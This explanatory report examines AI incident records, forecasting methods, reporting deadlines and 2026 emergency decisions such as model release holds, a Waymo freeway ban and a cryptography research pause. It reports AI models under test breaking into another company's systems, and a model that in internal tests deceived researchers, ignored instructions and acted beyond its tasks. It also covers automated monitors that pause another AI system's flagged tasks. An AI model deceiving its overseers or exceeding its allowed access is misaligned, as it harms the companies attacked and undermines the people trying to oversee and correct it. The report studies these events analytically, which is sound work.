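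If a robotaxi ran a red light and just missed a cyclist, the event would qualify for the first two collections but would not be a serious incident in the EU. A forecast of "the number of AI incidents by June" therefore has several right answers, unless the forecaster names the record to check it against. The forecaster also needs a rule for counting repeated failures, because a single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover one victim or hundreds.

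Leaving near misses out of incident records makes rare disasters harder to forecast. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a forecaster who predicted them would learn sooner whether the predictions were any good. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses to detect danger, but no widely used system does so for AI.

### Six phases and three corrections

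Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat incident reports much as health agencies treat case reports, which are also late, incomplete and sensitive to publicity. Instead of estimating an exact risk, they place each type of incident in one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence. Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody noticed one.
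2. Rare occurrence. Incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated. Incidents increase faster than use of the system.
4. Endemic, unmitigated. Incidents settle at a high rate, and no control has reduced it.
5. Endemic, mitigated. Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare, mitigated. Controls work, and incidents are few and minor.

The phases are meant to guide officials, who might only keep watch during the first two but investigate immediately during the third or fourth.

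The team first corrects the monthly counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention. If newspapers usually report six in ten incidents within a month, six reports from the latest month suggest that about ten incidents happened. To correct for exposure, the team divides the count by how much people use the system, measured, for example, in miles driven. It uses the volume of Google searches on a subject to estimate how far publicity has inflated the reports. The phase then depends on how far the month's figure lies from the average and whether the last three months show a rise.

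### Press reports against collision reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where this method can be checked, because California's collision reports do not depend on what journalists choose to cover. The team found 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in the AI Incident Database, then compared the monthly counts with California's from January 2019 onwards.

The correlation between the two was 0.123, which is close to no relationship. Late reporting does not explain this. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, and no shift made it statistically significant. When the team assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. (The paper counts 85 shared months, although the dates it gives span only 74.)

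Much of the mismatch comes from the 46 months in which the press reported nothing, since companies reported at least one collision to California in every one of them. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about a third of the time. A low correlation was likely because the two records cover different events. The press record includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas with a human driver in charge, while the official record includes minor collisions that few newspapers would cover. Still, an official who had only the press record would have learned almost nothing about collisions in California. Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, is one of the paper's authors, so hostility to the database is unlikely to explain the result.

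The phases are also sensitive to small changes because there are so few incidents. The press record never has more than four in a month, and under the team's rules one incident after two quiet months counts as rapid expansion. Lowering the threshold for high risk below half a standard deviation above the average moves 26 months, a fifth of the record, from "endemic, mitigated" to "endemic, unmitigated". The paper gives its threshold as 0.3 standard deviations, but its published results match 0.5.

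Press reports on self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event. A curve fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a typical report arrives within weeks and a few arrive years late. The early reports may be enough to confirm that a particular kind of accident has happened, but measuring a trend also requires the late ones. Even in 2001, when the reporting delay was much shorter, it kept ministers from seeing the epidemic's peak.

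### More incidents or more use

A count of incidents can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested in it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The team then estimated how many conversations involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot responded badly.

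| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total harm grew. But the estimates depend heavily on data from one company. OpenAI published the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning, and graded its own models' answers to difficult test conversations. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that both sets of figures held for every other chatbot. Allowing for errors in the estimates, they calculate a 59 per cent chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell, a 10 per cent chance that both rose, and a 32 per cent chance that the data are inconclusive.

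Officials deciding whether to wait need to know the total harm, because wider use adds to the harm done during a delay. They need the rate of harm per use to choose a remedy. If a system has become more dangerous, its developer should find and fix the fault, but if it is only more widely used, slowing its spread may do more good.

For self-driving cars, the incident rate comes from California's mileage figures. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the press reported 39 incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found that the rate fell over the period while the count stayed flat, and they suggest that growth in driving explains the incidents. That is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Companies report mileage only once a year, so a regulator can learn of a collision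 within ten days but may wait many months to learn whether collisions per mile are rising, even in one of the best-documented uses of AI.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are AI-made images, recordings or videos that imitate real people. No regulator counts them, and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues used 296 entries from the AI Incident Database, dated from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for exposure, they counted the stars given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. They used this figure, the volume of Google searches and a general trend over time to calculate how many incidents to expect, then looked for lasting changes in the gap between expected and recorded incidents.

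The gap rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, while the raw count did not surge until 2023. The model thus appears to show the change about a year earlier, which is the study's best evidence for using one.

But the team located the break afterwards, with data that included the surge, so nobody could have received this warning in 2022. In the paper's own checks, the estimated date also ranges from September 2021 to January 2023, and the latest date would give no early warning. The team connects the March 2022 break with the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but an appendix describes Roop as the trigger of the viral surge in 2023. A fair test would run the method month by month on only the data available at the time, as Probert and colleagues did with their model of the 2001 epidemic.

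Correcting for exposure can also hide a problem. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted figure was close to average because the tools had gained so many stars. Harm per user may have fallen, but it is just as possible that stars increased faster than use.

Since 2021, the median delay before the press reports a deepfake has been one day, though the average is 17 days. The press could therefore confirm a forecast that a new kind of public deepfake will appear almost as soon as one does.

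### Who should make the call

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no model of this kind can assign phases alone, and that a panel of experts should decide with the model's help. To demonstrate this with self-driving cars, they read the database's entries, set aside the Tesla crashes and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so risk depends mainly on how much the cars drive. From this they identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, a collision in June 2022 that marked Cruise's expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

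The paper reports that the reasoning identified two of the most important changes in the data. The nearest breaks in the collision record are in December 2021 and August 2023, so the experts' dates are about six months and two months late. That is good for a method that uses only news stories, but the example is weak support for the conclusion because the experts wrote the paper themselves, knew the history of the industry and had the collision record. Their assumption about safety also rules out the possibility that the cars had become more dangerous, which is what an official would most want to know. The paper acknowledges that the exercise found changes in deployment and not in underlying risk.

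A better test would be to give the press record to experts who have not seen the collision reports, ask them to name the phase each quarter, and compare their answers with the reports and the model's answers.

Whoever makes the judgment needs to show how they reached it, because others may repeat it as fact. Early in 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

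### Fleets and copies

Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company paused its operations. The collisions Cruise reported to California then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the number of self-driving incidents in the database, which draws on press reports, was slightly, though not significantly, higher in the six months after the pause than before, because journalists were writing more about the industry.

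Both companies could stop because each controlled its own cars. Users had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any government tried to regulate them, and nobody can recall the copies. Abraham and colleagues examined 22 measures against deepfakes and found a significant fall in the adjusted figure after TikTok updated its policies in August 2020. They found no detectable effect from the EU's AI Act or from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at a 2023 AI safety summit. They conclude that measures work when they reach a platform that can enforce them. The TikTok result is weak evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion is reasonable. It compares the three months before the change with the three months after, at a time when the database had about one deepfake incident every three or four months, so one or two incidents could have decided the result.

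Officials can wait for a confirmed incident before suspending a fleet, because they can still stop it then, and the suspension is temporary. Releasing software that anyone can copy is irreversible, and incident reports come only after the release, so waiting for them means losing the chance to prevent it. A developer deciding whether to publish such software has to rely on forecasts and tests done beforehand.

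### What companies' monitors miss

Companies should be able to detect some failures long before the press does. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, mostly engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative-AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. In other cloud services, people reported 13.7 per cent. The monitors for generative AI also gave more false alarms, 11.0 per cent against 3.8 per cent elsewhere.

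Nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. The services and their monitors should improve with time. But half of the serious incidents were slow or failing services and over a third were failed deployments, both of which software can measure. Only 14.5 per cent involved bad output, such as gibberish or a broken content filter, and users often reported these. Injuries and frauds mostly happen outside a company's systems, so monitors probably miss a larger share of harms to people than of technical faults, though the study cannot show how much larger. It also leaves out incidents that neither monitors nor people noticed.

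Identifying the cause of an AI incident can take days, even when the companies involved have technical staff and records to consult. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11 July 2026. Hugging Face reported a security incident the following week. On 21 July, ten days after the intrusion, OpenAI said that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that other developers then quickly identified similar incidents at their own firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The evidence may already have been in those firms' records before anyone looked for it.

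### Reporting deadlines

Several governments now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The last column of the table applies the threshold rule to the earlier example, in which the action costs 100 and harm starts at 50 and doubles every eight days, assuming that the report is a perfect test and arrives on the last permitted day.

| Report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? | Act without waiting if the probability is above |
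|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier model, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Yes | 0.96 |
| EU, high-risk system, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Postponed | 0.91 |
| New York, frontier model | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | 0.87 |
| EU, high-risk system, death | 10 days | Postponed | 0.59 |
| California, self-driving test car, any collision | 10 days | Yes | 0.59 |
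| California, frontier model, other critical incidents | 15 days | Yes | 0.43 |
| EU, high-risk system, other serious incidents | 15 days | Postponed | 0.43 |

Frontier models are among the largest AI models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law on them took effect in January 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. The EU deadlines apply to systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the deadlines will probably not apply to most providers before then. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

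With a 24- or 72-hour reporting deadline, waiting for the report makes sense in the example unless the forecast is very likely to be right. Fifteen days is too long if harm doubles every eight days, because the harm nearly quadruples in that time. If harm grows over months, any of these deadlines is short enough. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so a report can be on time even if nobody noticed the failure for months.

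Incident records are limited more by what companies must report than by how fast they must report it. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the definitions, under which a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion of damage. Loss of control or theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Apart from those made under the clause on deception, reports under the law would therefore confirm a forecast of disaster mostly after the disaster had happened. The laws also place the duty to report on developers, who cannot see what other people do with a model released for anyone to run. Matias and Zhang add that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

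Few people will be able to read the reports. New York has exempted them from its public records law. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that California will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. Officials in those states could check a forecast against a report, but outside forecasters could not. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would help officials elsewhere but not the public.

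Refuting a forecast is harder than confirming one, because no company has to report that nothing happened. If an AI system, such as one of those on the AIRO dashboard, forecasts a serious incident within 30 days and no report appears, there may have been no incident, nobody may have discovered it, or the company may have decided that it did not meet the definition. In the self-driving comparison, the months without press reports all had collisions. Regulators could make the absence of reports more informative by requiring every registered developer to file a short monthly return, even when there is nothing to report, with a figure for how much people used the system. California's critical incident reports have to include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, which is not enough information to calculate an incident rate.

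## Emergency decisions about AI systems in 2026

In the best-known emergency decisions about AI in 2026, developers and officials acted without waiting for official incident reports. They relied on test results, near misses, a working attack and, in one case, something close to a forecast. Most of their decisions were holding actions.

### OpenAI and the Astra models

OpenAI stopped or delayed its work three times in three months. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, Reuters's Deepa Seetharaman reported.

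The next delay followed a test of an OpenAI model. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" that its next model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's own rules, a critical model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this. Being unable to rule it out was weak evidence, but it was enough for a delay, which is easy to reverse. OpenAI also expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

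About four weeks later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and rated it critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So the worry was justified, but OpenAI still released the model, limiting its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists other safeguards, including stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The delay mainly gave OpenAI time to build protections.

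OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal tests, the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

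Outsiders cannot check those tests, but OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so its decision to withhold the model is fairly good evidence that the results were bad. Nobody will observe how the model would have behaved in public use, just as nobody observed what would have happened to the culled herds. But OpenAI can keep testing the model as long as it has a copy. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

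Holding a release has drawbacks. Customers had to do without GPT-6.1 Astra, which Gangwar writes was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A hold also does not reduce risks inside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so delaying their release would not have prevented the intrusion.

### Waymo's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted on events that had already happened. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo robotaxis had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another incident had involved highway patrol cars. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared clip of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break,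 in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses, so it would not cover these events.

On 11 November the DMV called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order became public six days later. Contrary to the Technopolis headline, it applied only to California, but Waymo chose to pause freeway rides everywhere and kept running on ordinary streets.

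It was the second such halt of the year. The DMV had restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo's corrections evidently did not fix the problem. The new restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

That will be hard to show. Suppose the cars had been entering closed work zones once in every million freeway miles. Waymo would need about three million miles without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen below that. Its driverless cars cannot drive those miles while they are barred from freeways. Waymo can use simulations, or perhaps cars with a human driver on board, but both give weaker evidence about driverless cars on real roads. The ban protects road workers, but it also makes it slower to gather the evidence that would justify lifting it. If robotaxis are safer than the drivers their passengers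 would otherwise use, a long ban could add to injuries.

### An attack that anyone could run

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute, for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. A researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography developed the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

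The expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. A computer doing a million steps a second would need about 585,000 years for 2^64 steps and a little over three days for 2^38. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

The attack was quick to confirm because it runs from start to finish, so anyone can choose a key, run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls checking such an attack "extremely easy". According to Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (2026), another cryptographer reported within about five hours that the result was correct, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public post.

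But HAWK's designers had more than 17 hours to decide. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to study it. Withdrawal was also a mild step, because nobody was using HAWK yet. The designers could propose it again with keys twice as long, though that would remove much of the reason for choosing it.

Anthropic's other result took far longer to check. The same model improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. It developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack worked. They could not test it by running it, because it requires 2^105 messages encrypted under the same key. Computer-checked proofs can help, but Green points out that an expert still has to make sure the theorem means what people think it means.

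If a model took a week to find a similar shortcut against a cipher in everyday use, officials might therefore have to wait a month for confirmation. In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model found flaws with immediate effects on real systems, a question that had become less hypothetical by December.

### The cryptography pause

The response to AI research on encryption came closest to acting on a forecast. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

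The forecast drew on test results. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers had independently discovered mathematical flaws in encryption methods that the internet relies on. The companies added that the flaws posed no immediate danger to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. Specialists can check whether a model has found a weakness, but the claim that a bigger search would break the encryption is a prediction by people at the labs.

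The public could not tell how much of the alarm came from each. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and that some people online feared banks were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

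Accounts differ on whether all three companies paused. In the Reuters report carried by Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources say that all three did, with Anthropic on hold since October and Google at a standstill since November. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them paused. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

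The Reuters account is the most detailed, and it is consistent with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, that the government was right to decide how such research was done. The NSA's denial may also be narrower than it sounds, because an agency can hold back one field of research without slowing technology in general.

The pause is reversible because the labs can resume the work, but it has already taken time. One of the Reuters sources said it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures were right and applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. The comparison is rough because a general lead in AI may not be a lead in code-breaking, and researchers frustrated by the pause have reason to stress the delay.

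The case for the pause depends mostly on how rivals would get the same results. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work, and a pause leaves less to steal. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, quoted in the Reuters report, expects foreign companies to do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If he is right, the pause mainly keeps American defenders from learning what others will discover anyway.

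A pause in research also differs from the livestock movement ban of 2001, which gave vets time to trace infected sheep. Researchers find out whether AI can break an encryption method by letting it try, so a pause stops most of the learning. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, which would allow some of the learning to continue.

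The government's other step did not depend on the forecast being right. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is built to resist quantum computers. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own transitions, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027.

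Replacing encryption is expensive, but organisations needed to do it anyway because of quantum computers. They also have reason to act now, because spies can store encrypted messages and read them years later if they learn how. The warning was harder to take back, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value after the announcement.

### Hurried repairs

AI systems also find ordinary software flaws faster than organisations can repair them. In November, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or caused by bad actors (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI. But the director of national intelligence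 attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Banks gave a similar explanation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

These statements are compatible, because several organisations can break their own systems in the same week by rushing repairs, without any attack or shared fault. But only some of the failures have been traced to rushed repairs, so it would be wrong to blame the whole cluster on AI.

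Patching reverses the choice that ministers faced over the cull, because the hurried action may itself cause an outage. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of causing an outage that does 100 units of damage, and three days of testing would catch the fault. An attack through the unpatched flaw would do 1,000 units of damage. The expected damage from patching at once is 2 units. The expected damage from waiting is 1,000 units multiplied by the chance of an attack in those three days, so patching at once is better if that chance is above 0.2 per cent.

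The chance could easily be higher than that for a flaw that attackers already know about. An organisation can reduce the risk by patching 5 per cent of its machines first and watching them for a few hours. It can usually remove a faulty patch, but it cannot undo the hours passengers spent waiting for a grounded flight.

### What a developer or government can undo

The 2026 decisions were mostly easy to reverse, but developers and governments have other options. The ranking below runs from easiest to hardest to undo. *Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model.

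| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What the decision-maker cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a service | Yes, by restarting it | Use lost during the pause |
| Revoking a user's access | Yes, by restoring it | Interrupted work, and anything the user already took from the model |
| Holding a release | Yes, by releasing later | Benefits and income lost during the delay |
| Deleting a model | Only by training a similar one | That exact model, and the chance to study it |
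| Publishing a flaw | No, but repairs can limit the harm | Secrecy |
| Releasing weights | No | Control over every copy |

Developers have treated the last row differently from other releases. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of a model that people could download and run themselves, for the second time in four weeks, to run extra safety tests. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, the company could not retract the weights once it had released them. OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra on servers it controls, so it can restrict the model or switch it off, but it cannot recall an attack program that a user has already copied.

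The order of the middle rows is debatable. A deleted model may be easy to replace if the developer kept the training data and code, or very expensive if it did not. Deletion has the same drawback as culling a healthy flock, because afterwards nobody can find out whether the danger was real. A developer alarmed by a test could instead encrypt the weights and keep them offline. Deletion would be better only if the developer thought it could not protect the stored copy from theft.

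Deciding whether to publish a flaw is difficult because secrecy can also do harm. Anthropic kept the HAWK attack private for at least four weeks, which was safe because nobody depended on HAWK. When a flaw affects systems in use, secrecy gives defenders time to prepare but leaves them unaware of what they need to fix. In their December statement, the companies told the public to move to new methods but withheld how they had found the weaknesses.

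### Acting on alerts without a person

People made the decisions described above, and none of them took an irreversible step on an automated forecast alone. But these are a few well-known cases, and someone may have done so elsewhere. Software already takes milder steps by itself. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, unless it is nearly closing time. No one has to decide whether the fall is justified, and trading resumes afterwards.

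An AI monitor could do something similar when another AI system appears to be misbehaving. OpenAI monitors Astra's activity and has trained the model so that the company can treat users differently if they are flagged as potentially high risk. Such a flag is a kind of forecast about a person, and most of the people flagged may be harmless.

Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks a day, ten of which are harmful. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, so only nine of its roughly 1,009 alerts are correct. Suppose a harmful task does 500 units of harm if it continues until a person looks at it. Automatically stopping a flagged task then prevents about 4.5 units of harm on average. If a pause does 1 unit of harm, because a person has to restart the task, the monitor should pause every flagged task automatically. If it instead deleted the customer's files, doing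 100 units of harm each time, it would do far more harm than it prevented.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are scattered, but a software update could make the monitor flag half of all tasks at once, and automatically pausing them would cause an outage. To limit this risk, a monitor that normally pauses about 1,000 tasks a day could alert a person when it reaches 2,000 and stop pausing tasks until someone has checked the alarms. This limit would be dangerous in a real attack large enough to exceed it, so the person would have to be available within minutes.

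### Why the cases cannot give a false-alarm rate

The HAWK attack is the easiest alarm in this section to judge, because outsiders could run it. The Waymo incidents were real, but nobody knows how many injuries the ban prevented. Nobody outside the government and the labs can judge the forecast about encryption, and even the people who made it may not know for some time whether it was right.

Even if the five alarms were a random sample and had all proved correct, the true share of false alarms could be as high as 45 per cent. The sample is not random, because journalists are more likely to hear about an alarm if a company cancels a product or a regulator issues an order. An engineer who pauses a test for an afternoon, finds a faulty sensor and restarts the test will probably not make the news.

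Suppose there are 100 alarms in a year and 80 are false. If the press reports half of the true ones and one in twenty of the false ones, readers see ten true alarms and four false ones. The share of false alarms would appear to be 29 per cent instead of 80.

Government secrecy makes the count harder still. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this scrutiny quiet are unclear. Some of those decisions may have prevented serious harm, and others may have been mistakes. Missed alarms are also hard to count, because nobody makes a decision about a danger they didn't notice. To estimate how often either error occurs, researchers would need a log of every alarm, including those staff dismissed, and of what later happened.
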